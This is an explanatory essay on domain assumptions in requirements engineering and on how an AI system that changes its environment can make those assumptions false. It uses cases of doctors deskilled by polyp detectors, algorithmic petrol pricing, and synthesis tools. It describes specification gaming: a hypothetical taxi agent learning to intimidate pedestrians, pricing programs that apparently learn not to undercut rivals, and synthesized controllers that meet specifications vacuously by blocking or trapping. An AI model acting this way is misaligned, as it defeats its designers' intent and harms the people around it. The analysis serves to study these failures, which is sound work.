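# Domain facts and requirements when an AI system can change its environment

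## Requirements, specifications and facts about the world

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a computer system has to achieve in the world, and what has to be true of the world for the system to achieve it. Its practitioners distinguish facts about the world from requirements, which state what a customer wants. In a lift system, it is a fact that the car moves only up and down its shaft, and a requirement that it come when a passenger presses the button. Engineers then argue that the facts, together with the behaviour they have specified for the system, are enough to meet the requirements.

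The argument is sound only if the facts stay true while the system runs. This condition is easy to meet for a lift, because the controller cannot change the shaft. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses its own actions may be able to change much more, including people's habits, physical conditions and the institutions around it. If the engineers assumed any of these were fixed, the system's own behaviour can make their argument fail.

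Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from papers that Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they were both puzzled by basic issues such as control, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood them better. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated failures caused by plain programming errors, as in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from failures in which the hardware works and the software meets its specification but the result is still wrong, sometimes disastrously. In the second case, somebody has misidentified the requirement or reasoned badly about the world the system was going into.

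### The machine and its environment

The machine is the computer system that the developers will build. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor and winding gear, the doors, the car, the buttons and the passengers. The boundary between machine and environment depends on the project. For someone writing an operating system kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

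The machine and its environment affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. Turning on the lift motor is a single event that happens in both the motor switch and the machine. The state of a sensor in the shaft is also the state of a bit in the machine's memory. Many other phenomena are private to one side. For example, the machine takes no part when a passenger gives up waiting and walks off.

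One party controls each shared event. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines control as the power to perform an event spontaneously, unless something else rules it out. The machine controls the motor switch, and the environment controls the sensor because only the moving car can trip it. But a party without control may still have influence. In the paper's example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, visitors control the pushing of the barrier, but the machine can stop them by locking it. The machine has no influence over coins, since it can neither make a visitor insert one nor prevent it.

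A requirement is a condition on the environment that people want the machine to make true. The customer chooses it and can usually state it without mentioning the machine. Customers tend to care about things the computer does not affect directly. An elevator passenger wants the car at the right floor, but the car's position is not a phenomenon the machine shares with its environment, so something has to carry the effect from the motor switch to the car.

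### How a switch and a sensor move a lift

In Jackson's lift, four given properties of the environment do the carrying:

- With the polarity set to upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor coming on.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
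- If the motor goes off during a climb, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

Suppose a passenger on the third floor calls a lift car that is standing at the first. The machine sets the polarity to upwards and switches on the motor, and the car starts moving within 0.2 seconds. The car can only travel up the shaft, so it passes the second floor and approaches the third. The machine has no direct access to the car's position, but a sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the third floor, and the machine then switches the motor off. The car runs on for 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The machine has brought the passenger a lift only by controlling the motor and reading a sensor.

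If wear in the equipment let the car run on for 12 inches instead of 8, the car would stop 3.75 inches above the floor, high enough to trip over. The machine would have done exactly what it did before, so an engineer who tested only the software would find nothing wrong with it.

The given properties also limit which requirements a program can meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to drop a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed a button or which one left, so no program could meet this requirement unless somebody changed the lift.

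### Two moods and one argument

Jackson names the two kinds of statement after grammatical moods. An indicative statement describes what is true, and an optative one expresses a wish. The four lift properties are indicative. Indicative statements are the domain assumptions, which Jackson writes as E. He defines them as conditions known to be true whatever the machine's properties and behaviour, though he grants that a new system nearly always changes its surroundings. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a teaching page based on Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", describes the indicative as covering the environment "without or in spite of the machine" and the optative as covering what people would like "because of the machine".

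The wording of a sentence does not determine its mood, meaning whether it expresses a wish or describes a fact. "Nobody enters the zoo without paying" is a wish while the turnstile is being designed and a description once it works. Jackson and Zave therefore determine a statement's mood by where it appears in the documents, so they don't have to rewrite every requirement once the system satisfies it.

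The specification, S, stands between the facts and the requirement, R. Like R, it is optative, but it describes only the machine's behaviour at its interface with the environment. Jackson and Zave require that a specification mention only shared phenomena, constrain only events that the machine controls, and make those constraints depend only on what has already happened. "The car shall come to the third floor" breaks the first of these rules. "When the sensor at the third floor comes on, switch off the motor" satisfies all three, and a programmer could implement it without knowing anything about lifts.

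The turnstile shows how engineers use facts about the world to get from R to S. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the machine cannot detect entries. A visitor must push the barrier before entering, each push lets in one person, and nobody can push a locked barrier, so it is enough for the machine to ensure that pushes never exceed coins. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push, so the machine has 760 milliseconds in which to lock. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits for some of that time before locking, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

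The whole relationship fits on one line:

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be deduced from the statements on its left. If the environment has the properties in E, and a machine operating in it behaves as S describes, then R holds, and the deduction needs no further knowledge of the environment. This is called the satisfaction argument. In *From Worlds to Machines*, an essay on Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde explains the term and adds the condition that the statements on the left be consistent with one another.

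The customer is responsible for R and decides what is worth having. Requirements engineers and the domain experts they consult are responsible for E, and have to find out whether its statements are true and will stay true in service. Programmers must build a machine that meets S, and Jackson requires that they be able to do so using only logic and knowledge of the computer. This division saves programmers from having to study lifts and lift experts from having to read code, but it also leaves the people who build the machine badly placed to notice when E has stopped being true.

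Van Lamsweerde describes a serious incident involving an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a film of water, a plane can slide without its wheels turning. Engineers who reasoned correctly from that assumption could still have specified the wrong behaviour.

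He also sorts the contents of E by how firmly they hold. Some are laws of nature. Some are hypotheses about conditions of use, such as that nobody will operate a car's handbrake below −50°. Others are expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, and people may need written procedures to meet it. Van Lamsweerde therefore counts expectations as prescriptive. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea that E is purely indicative, because a statement about what drivers will do is partly a hope. The satisfaction argument still takes expectations as given, as it does laws of physics.

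### A polyp detector and the doctor beside it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. GI Genius, a device made by the Italian company Linkverse, sits between the camera's video processor and the screen. When its neural network detects a likely polyp, the device puts a green square over the spot and makes a short sound. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared the latest version in May as an aid to the doctor, not a replacement for clinical decision making. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which the tool raised detection whatever the doctor's skill.

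A satisfaction argument for such a tool might run as follows, with round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- **R:** The doctor finds at least 90% of the polyps that come into the camera's view.
- **S:** Whenever the network classes a region of the incoming picture as a lesion, the machine displays a green square over that region and makes a sound. Otherwise it passes the picture on unmarked.
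- **E1:** At least 80% of the polyps in view produce a picture that the network classes as a lesion.
- **E2:** The doctor looks at every marked spot and recognises a polyp when there is one.
- **E3:** With no mark to help, the doctor still finds at least half of the polyps that the tool misses.

The 80% of polyps that are marked plus half of the remaining 20% makes 90%, so R holds. If the doctor starts finding only a quarter of the unmarked polyps, the total drops to 85% and R fails, even though the software hasn't changed. S cannot refer to polyps because the machine shares only the video with its environment, so E1 plays the same role as the sensor property in the lift example. Developers can check E1 on recorded examinations before they sell the tool. E3 is an expectation about a person, and it has to hold for as long as the tool is in use.

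The real safety case relies on the doctor in much the same way. The FDA's 2021 decision summary, which appears on Innolitics' *GI Genius* page, covers a test on 338 polyps in recorded colonoscopies. The tool marked all but one of them in at least one frame of video. Only about 82% had a mark by the time the average expert would have spotted the polyp, and the figure falls to about 35% if only marks that lasted more than half a second are counted. The tool also marked large polyps in a smaller share of frames than small ones, roughly 33% against 65% in one analysis. The FDA commented that doctors are less likely to miss large polyps, which is a version of E3.

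There was also clinical evidence from an Italian trial, whose summary gives results for 263 patients at low risk of cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma or carcinoma in 55.1% of the patients they examined with the tool and 42.0% of those they examined without it. This is good evidence that the pairing of doctor and tool worked. But the six doctors did equal numbers of examinations with and without the tool, so they kept practising unaided throughout. The comparison therefore does not show how well a doctor will find unmarked polyps after months of having the tool always on.

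In an order published in the Federal Register (2023), the FDA listed errors due to "user overreliance on the device" among the risks, and required labelling and a usability assessment to address them. For GI Genius, the assessment was a 19-point questionnaire covering topics such as the visibility of the markers and the speed of the device. A warning label may make a doctor more careful, but neither measure tracks whether E3 remains true, and clinical evidence has since called E3 into question.

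The part of GI Genius that detects polyps can only mark a picture and make a sound. An agent that picks its own actions may reach its goal by changing the doctor's attention, the hospital's routines or anything else that E describes. Its designers can then no longer treat E as settled in advance, because whether E stays true depends partly on what the agent does.

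## What it means for a fact to hold whatever the machine does

Jackson's definition of a domain assumption seems to rule out this dependence, since E may contain only what is true regardless of how the machine behaves. Yet under the heading "The indicative context", Jackson also requires E to describe the environment as it will be with the machine in operation. If the doctor in the polyp example looks less carefully once the tool is introduced, E must describe the less careful doctor. But the machine caused that change, so it seems odd to call the description true regardless of how the machine behaves.

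### Three readings of one definition

The word "irrespective" could be asking for any of three things. Jackson does not list them himself, but they come apart as soon as a machine affects its surroundings:

- On the beforehand reading, E is true before anyone installs the machine.
- On the in-service reading, E is true while this particular machine, built to S, is running.
- On the any-behaviour reading, E stays true whatever the machine does with the controls it has.

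An invented case shows the difference. The detector's network can never recognise certain polyps, so only the doctor can find them, and the doctor's attention depends on how the tool behaves.

| What the machine does | Share of these polyps that the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody has installed it | 60% |
| Marks a spot only when the network is fairly sure | 50% |
| Marks every faint suspicion, so that most marks are false alarms | 25% |

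Assumption E3 was that the doctor finds at least half of the polyps that the tool misses. This is true beforehand, and also in service if the hospital installs the cautious machine. It fails the any-behaviour reading, because the doctor finds only 25% of the missed polyps when the machine marks every faint suspicion.

Jackson rejects the beforehand reading because the indicative and the optative do not differ in time. Both describe properties that hold while the system is running, but the environment guarantees the indicative properties and the machine has to guarantee the optative ones. If a system alters its environment, engineers need the altered properties. Jackson says that traffic patterns and human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict, and he accepts that a bad prediction puts a false statement into E.

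The in-service reading is enough when S fixes what the machine will do. The satisfaction argument covers only machines that satisfy S, so if S prescribes cautious marking, the argument doesn't depend on how the doctor would cope with constant false alarms. The doctor working with the cautious machine still finds half of the unmarked polyps, so R holds. Few specifications fix one exact behaviour, though. Jackson and Zave's turnstile, for example, may lock at once or wait for part of its 760 milliseconds. E therefore has to be true under every behaviour that S permits, which is a modest demand when S permits little variation.

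R has to follow from E and S alone, so the engineers have to write any reaction doctors have to the tool into E, even if everybody already knows about it.

This makes their work partly circular. They use E to work out S, but on the in-service reading they cannot be sure of E until they know which machine will be running. Suppose a trial of the finished tool shows that doctors now find only a quarter of the unmarked polyps. To get back to 90%, the developers would have to raise the share the network recognises from 80% to about 87%. Doctors might then relax a little more with the better tool, and someone would have to measure again. If the machine's behaviour is fixed, the engineers can at least repeat this cycle, since they can install each version and watch what happens.

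They cannot do so with an agent when nobody knows in advance how it will behave. If the specification amounts to "mark the screen in whatever way gets the most polyps found", it permits cautious marking, constant marking and many behaviours nobody has thought of. The looser S is, the more behaviours E has to hold under, until the in-service reading is as strict as the any-behaviour reading. Engineers who write E before they know what the agent will do therefore need facts that the agent cannot make false. If they later froze its policy and could predict its actions, the in-service reading would be enough again, but having a copy of the trained network is not enough to predict them.

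Teaching definitions tend to hide the choice between these readings. The phrase "without or in spite of the machine", from a University of Waterloo page, combines the beforehand reading with something like the any-behaviour reading. A doctor who has relaxed because of the tool fits neither half of the phrase. Course slides from the University of Washington describe the indicative as how things are "regardless of the behavior of the system", and give the example that each seat is in one and only one theatre. No booking program can put a seat in two theatres, so the example is true on all three readings and doesn't show students how they differ.

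The any-behaviour reading is very demanding if taken strictly. Even the lift's 8-inch run-on fails it, because a controller that switched the motor on and off all night would wear out the equipment. This isn't a concern in practice, since S forbids that behaviour. An agent's designers have to settle for fewer assumptions or restrict what the agent can do. Computer scientists have formal versions of the test, in which an assumption passes if the environment has a strategy that keeps it true whatever the machine does.

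### Laws of nature and expectations of people

Van Lamsweerde distinguishes the world-as-is from the world-to-be. The world-as-is is the part of the world with the problem, before anyone builds a machine to solve it. The world-to-be is the same part of the world with the machine working in it. In his running example, a controller that releases a car's handbrake automatically, the world-as-is consists of cars without the controller. He wants engineers to study both worlds, and he also allows for later "worlds-to-be-next", in which drivers have got used to the automatic handbrake and may want something different from it.

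For van Lamsweerde, as for Jackson, E belongs to the world-to-be, but their wording differs slightly. Jackson speaks of the environment as it will be, and van Lamsweerde of the world as it should be once the machine is operating. An engineer who follows van Lamsweerde's wording too closely could fill E with the drivers the project hopes for rather than those it predicts.

His classes of statement help show which parts of E are at risk. Laws of nature automatically pass the any-behaviour reading. Hypotheses about conditions of use may fail it, and expectations of people are weaker still. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson's later work, calls people "biddable" components, meaning that we can ask them to do something but cannot rely on them as we would on a motor. Jackson notes that a single person is likely to have properties of both moods. A doctor's eyesight is a given, for example, but the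 doctor also has a duty to look at every marked spot, which the hospital can only require.

Many physical facts in E, such as the lift's 8-inch run-on, are not laws of nature. An engineer who treats them as laws may overestimate how reliably they hold.

To find weak assumptions, van Lamsweerde has engineers negate each doubtful statement and look for circumstances that would make the negation true. The handbrake controller releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to set off. But switching on the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the controller could release the brake of a car whose driver wants to stay put. The engineers can add a condition about the air conditioning to the rule, or give the driver a button.

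The air conditioning in this example is a separate device that the machine doesn't control. If one agent controlled both devices, it could speed up the engine itself, even though nothing about the driver or the laws of physics had changed. Whether the engine sped up would then depend on the agent's choices rather than on hot weather. So engineers looking for ways an assumption might fail have to include the agent's own actions, and each control they give the agent adds more possibilities to check.

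### Doctors before, during and after the polyp detector

When a machine changes its environment, it helps to know whether the change brought the machine closer to the goal its designers set. A change that didn't is an accident, and engineers may catch it by measuring. A change that did will tend to continue and grow if the machine adjusts its behaviour to its results.

The best evidence about doctors' unaided skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at how often doctors found an adenoma unaided. The centres had introduced a polyp detector, Olympus's ENDO-AID, in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The detector switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.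 The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the detector arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

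The doctors kept practising without the tool on about half of their examinations, but this apparently did not stop their unaided detection rate from falling. With the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. The tool seems to add 2.9 percentage points compared with the unaided examinations of the same months. Detection with the tool was still 3.1 points lower than before it arrived, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may owe part of their good results to this effect, because the doctors who performed the unaided examinations in those trials were also using a tool in other examinations. The Italian trial of GI Genius had that design.

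The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, aided and unaided together, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The mix of patients may have changed in ways that the adjustment missed, and doctors with nearly twice the work may have looked less carefully. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their initial rates had been high by chance. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

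The study also measures something slightly different from E3, which is about a doctor who has the tool switched on and has to notice a polyp that it failed to mark. The Polish doctors knew that the tool was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a closer experiment, in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when a detector was running. To test E3 directly, somebody would have to collect the polyps that the tool missed and count how many the doctors found anyway.

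A newer study from Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI detector, then with one called GI Genius, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because polyp size can be recorded without the laboratory report needed to identify an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and then to 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

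The two studies conflict less than it may appear. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the tool away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss of skill may be real but temporary. The Polish timing is the relevant one for the satisfaction argument, because E has to be true while the machine is in use. The Norwegian timing would matter more to a hospital whose tool had broken down.

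The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss among experienced doctors either. Its confidence interval reaches down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which from a starting rate of 28.3% would mean a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of ordinary practice in which to improve, and some of them did very few examinations in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and co-workers, in which unaided detection held up over three years, but those doctors may also have improved through ordinary practice during that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. On balance, E3 looks doubtful for experienced doctors who routinely use a detector, but nobody has shown it to be false.

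A polyp detector marks regions of an image, and it would mark the same regions whether the doctor was attentive or bored. It does not work toward a detection rate, so it gained nothing from the change. But if its developers chose between versions by comparing aided with unaided examinations in the same hospital, a version that made doctors worse at unaided work would look better. Over several rounds, they could end up with a tool that damages skill, even though nobody wanted one and no single version adapted to anything.

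### Street crossings and road surfaces

Jackson's other example was traffic, and an invented traffic case shows that whether a machine causes a habit is separate from whether it gains from it. A city requires automated taxis to cross its centre in at most 12 minutes. The specification is that a taxi stops whenever somebody steps into the road ahead of it. After observing the streets, the engineers assume that people will step out in front of a taxi about twice per trip, delaying it by 20 seconds each time. A trip with 11 minutes of driving therefore takes 11 minutes and 40 seconds.

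People have been cautious because a human driver might not stop in time. After some months they learn that the taxis always stop, and they begin to step out nine times per trip. The stops now take up 3 minutes of a 14-minute trip. Every taxi has obeyed S, but the requirement fails because the taxis' behavior has made an expectation about pedestrians false.

Suppose an agent drives the taxis, aims for short trips and can choose how late to brake. If it brakes late and hard, it frightens people, who go back to waiting on the kerb or become more timid than before, so trips get shorter. The agent has changed the same habit in the opposite direction. It can learn to do this without planning to intimidate anyone, if its learning process keeps whatever shortens trips. A city official who looked only at journey times would see the requirement more than met.

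Physical conditions can stop holding without any human habit being involved. Engineers who decide how thick to make a road must make an assumption about where the wheels will run. Human drivers wander a little from side to side. Suppose this spreads lorry tyres over a strip twice as wide as a tyre, so that any one point in the strip takes about half the passes. Automated lorries that all held exactly the same line would double the number of passes a year on the track they followed. If wear depends only on the number of passes, a surface built for 20 years would then last 10.

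The assumption that traffic spreads its load across the lane was true before these lorries used the road, but then it failed. The laws of mechanics did not change. Each lorry steers for the centre of its lane and gains nothing from a rut. Because this steering rule is fixed, an engineer who knew it could have worked out the extra wear before the first lorry set off, and could have had the lorries vary their position in the lane.

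### Petrol stations that match every cut

Pricing software supplies a measured case in which the machines do appear to gain. The ordinary reason for letting petrol stations set their own prices can take the form of a satisfaction argument:

- **R:** Margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price, stay low.
- **S:** Each station's program sets the price that will bring that station the most profit.
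- **E:** A station that cuts its price draws customers away from its rivals before they respond.

In a made-up example, a station sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre and earns €80 an hour. If it cuts the price by a cent and sells 1,500 litres, it earns €105, so a program that maximizes profit will make the cut. But if the rival matches the cut at once, the station still sells 1,000 litres, now at a margin of 7 cents, and earns €70, so the same program will leave the price alone. E is a claim about how slowly rivals respond, and a program that watches competitors' prices all day can respond very fast.

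Such programs became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In a summary with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and the reactions to shocks in the oil price and in the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

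A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, since a station with an unusually good manager might both buy the software and earn more. The economists therefore used the decisions of brand headquarters, which may help their stations pay for new technology. They could not see those decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

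The pattern across markets suggests that competition is the reason. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase in margins, though they should have benefited too if the software had worked only by predicting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them adopted the software, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Clark and Ershov add that stations in the fully automated markets became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to answer an increase. This is close to the evidence required for the argument, because an immediate answer removes the reward for cutting.

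In an early draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. They took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut one another. Before later revisions, they estimated the average rise at 9%, or 0.7 cents a litre.

All of this rests on guesses about who had the software. A brand that changed its whole pricing strategy in 2017 could look like an adopter, and its stations' margins might have risen for reasons unrelated to the software. The economists say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. Experimental evidence also suggests that people can weaken the effect. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that colludes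 when it plays against itself. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the treatment and the round, but there was only limited evidence that prices became more collusive. Participants kept overriding the algorithm or undercutting its prices, which put others off adopting it. The effect may be stronger in real markets, where firms would have more reason to adopt software they believed to be profitable. According to Clark and Ershov, the vendors say most of their customers let the software run without intervening.

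If Assad and colleagues are right, the programs increased profit, which is their goal, by making E false. Profit rose because cutting prices had stopped paying. A program doesn't need to represent competition as an obstacle to do this. It only has to repeat what has earned money before, which is roughly how many of these products learn.

Competition authorities have mostly looked for explicit communication between firms, on the assumption that firms must talk to each other to keep prices high together. Clark and Ershov explain that this made sense when people set prices, because nobody can inspect the private rules people follow. Pricing programs can make the assumption false, since they can arrive at high prices without communicating. In most countries, a firm that adopts such a program on its own breaks no law. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could examine the code or test it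 in simulated markets.

Since April 2026, Germany has directly limited price increases by allowing a station to raise its price only once a day, at noon. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal cartel office has recorded many departures from the rule. A program can still match a rival's price cut within minutes, because the rule restricts only increases. The rule is itself an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, because the authorities have to rely on stations to obey it.

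The petrol stations also complicate the any-behaviour reading. In the small markets, margins did not rise when only some of the stations adopted the software. An engineer could have tested one program exhaustively against human rivals and seen no effect on margins. The any-behaviour reading protects anyone here only if "whatever the machine does" also covers the other stations' machines, including machines not yet bought.

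## Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

If the pricing programs made E false, they did so because high margins earn money. A false assumption can also help a machine meet its specification, because the specification requires nothing of the machine once the assumption fails. This problem occurs in reactive synthesis, in which a tool automatically constructs a controller from a logical specification. Some of these controllers do nothing useful but still satisfy the specification as written by making its assumptions false, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

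### Building a controller from a formula

Reactive synthesis, a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957, is the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. A reactive controller keeps running and responding to its environment, as a lift controller does, instead of computing one answer and stopping. At each time step, the environment sets some input signals and the controller sets some outputs. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) treats this as a game in which the controller must make the specification true whatever the environment does. If the controller has a strategy that always succeeds, the specification is realizable, and a synthesis tool turns the strategy into a program or a circuit.

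Few useful specifications are realizable against an environment that may do anything at all. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, give the example of a robot that has to patrol two rooms with a door between them. If the door can stay shut forever, no controller can carry out the patrol, so the engineers assume that the door always opens again eventually. The usual target for synthesis is then

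Ass → Gua

Ass stands for the assumptions about the environment and Gua for the guarantees that the controller has to deliver. They correspond roughly to E and R, and the tool has to find a machine to fill the place of S. The arrow is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write its truth table as a matrix of desirability, in which a higher number is better:

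| | Ass false | Ass true |
|---|---|---|
| **Gua false** | 1 | 0 |
| **Gua true** | 1 | 1 |

A controller can get the full score either by making Gua true or by making Ass false. If Ass is false, the score is the same whether or not Gua is true.

Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player is injured during the match. The coach can literally keep this promise either by working hard and winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. The owners accepted the condition because nobody can be sure of winning with an injured team, and it didn't occur to them that the coach might cause an injury.

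### A controller that never grants a request

A small example from the same paper shows how a controller can do this with nothing but silence. At any step the environment may make a request, r, and the controller may issue a grant, g. The specification has two assumptions and one guarantee, in a notation called linear temporal logic:

- **Requests recur: GF r.** F means "now or at some later step", and G means "now and at every later step". Together they say that, however long the run has lasted, another request is still to come.
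- **No request is repeated before a grant: G(r → X(¬r W g)).** X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". W means "until", in a weak sense that allows the wait to last forever. After a request, then, the environment makes no further request until it sees a grant.
- **The guarantee: G(r → X g).** A grant follows every request at the next step.

The obvious controller grants each request one step after it arrives. This makes the guarantee true whatever the environment does.

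Suppose a controller never grants anything, and the environment makes a request at step 1. The environment is assumed to keep making requests, but not to repeat a request before a grant. If it makes no further requests, it breaks the first assumption, and if it requests again, it breaks the second. The environment could satisfy either assumption alone, but the controller prevents it from satisfying both by never granting a request.

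| What the environment does | Which assumption fails | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Requests at step 1, then waits forever | Requests recur | Fails at step 2 |
| Requests at step 1 and again at step 50 | No request is repeated before a grant | Fails at step 2 |
| Never makes a request | Requests recur | Holds, since there is nothing to grant |

Ass is false in all three rows, so the silent controller scores 1 every time, the same as the controller that grants promptly. A synthesis tool using this formula therefore has no basis for choosing between them.

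Bloem and colleagues accept that someone might want this behaviour if the environment is an opponent, but often it isn't. Engineers may build a large system one component at a time, using assumptions to summarise what the other components do. A component that forces the others to break those assumptions damages the system it belongs to.

### The stricter reading in GR(1) synthesis

Many synthesis tools use a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1) because they can solve it much faster than the full language. GR(1) synthesis also gives the arrow a stricter meaning, and the difference depends on the distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite step and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens,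 so no finite part of a run can violate it, because the good thing could still happen later.

Under the strict reading, the controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment satisfies the safety assumptions. If only a liveness assumption fails, the controller must still keep its safety guarantees.

This rules out the silent controller. "A grant follows every request at the next step" is a safety guarantee, and the silent controller breaks it at step 2. An environment that makes one request and then waits never breaks a safety assumption. It does break the assumption that requests recur, but that is a liveness assumption, so breaking it does not permit the controller to break the guarantee. The tool has to find another strategy, such as granting promptly.

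The strict reading also exposes some specifications that are impossible to meet. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* gives an example with two signals, x for the environment and y for the controller. The environment should keep x on and make x and y equal infinitely often. The controller should keep y equal to x and turn y off infinitely often. With x always on, no controller can do both. The specification is still realizable under the ordinary reading, because a controller can set y to the opposite of x, so the two are never equal and the environment's assumption fails. It is unrealizable under the strict reading, so the engineer learns that something is wrong.

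But the silent controller can win again when Bloem and colleagues weaken the guarantee in the request example from "a grant follows at the next step" to "a grant follows eventually", or G(r → F g). This guarantee is a liveness property. A silent controller never breaks it at any definite step, because a grant could still come later, so the strict reading no longer rules that controller out. The controller wins by staying silent because the environment must then break an assumption. If the environment waits forever, it breaks the assumption that requests recur, and if it sends another request, it breaks the assumption about repeats.

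Engineers could replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as "within ten steps". This turns the guarantee back into a safety property and resembles the form that Jackson prescribes for specifications, in which the machine must cause an event within a stated time. A deadline is not always possible, however. The patrol robot can't guarantee that it will reach the other room within 20 steps if the only assumption about the door is that it will open eventually.

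Suppose the engineers give the door a deadline too, by assuming that it opens at least once every 10 steps. The example from Ehlers and colleagues also includes a safety assumption that the door never opens while the robot is standing close to it on the inside. The robot can therefore stand there for 10 steps and make the door miss its deadline before the robot misses its own. Because the environment broke a safety assumption first, even the strict reading excuses the robot from all its requirements.

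### Robots that block the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that tools regularly produce such controllers, and describes one from a tool called slugs, which uses the strict reading. The example is a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot starts at the lower right and has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A second robot, which the specification treats as a moving obstacle, starts at the lower left. The engineers assume that it will keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners, and so can't block the middle forever.

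The robot and the obstacle could easily take turns. But in the strategy that slugs found, the robot waits for the obstacle to go up through the middle, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there for good. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption about the obstacle is false, and the robot no longer has to visit the upper left. If the obstacle doesn't set off at the start, the robot stays in the middle and traps it.

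The tool is working correctly. The standard GR(1) algorithm looks for positions from which the controller can ensure that either it makes progress towards its next goal or some liveness assumption stays unfulfilled forever. The algorithm accepts both outcomes because both satisfy the formula. On a larger grid of 15 by 8 cells, Ehlers and colleagues found that the robot would go and corner a moving obstacle unless it was already very close to its own goal.

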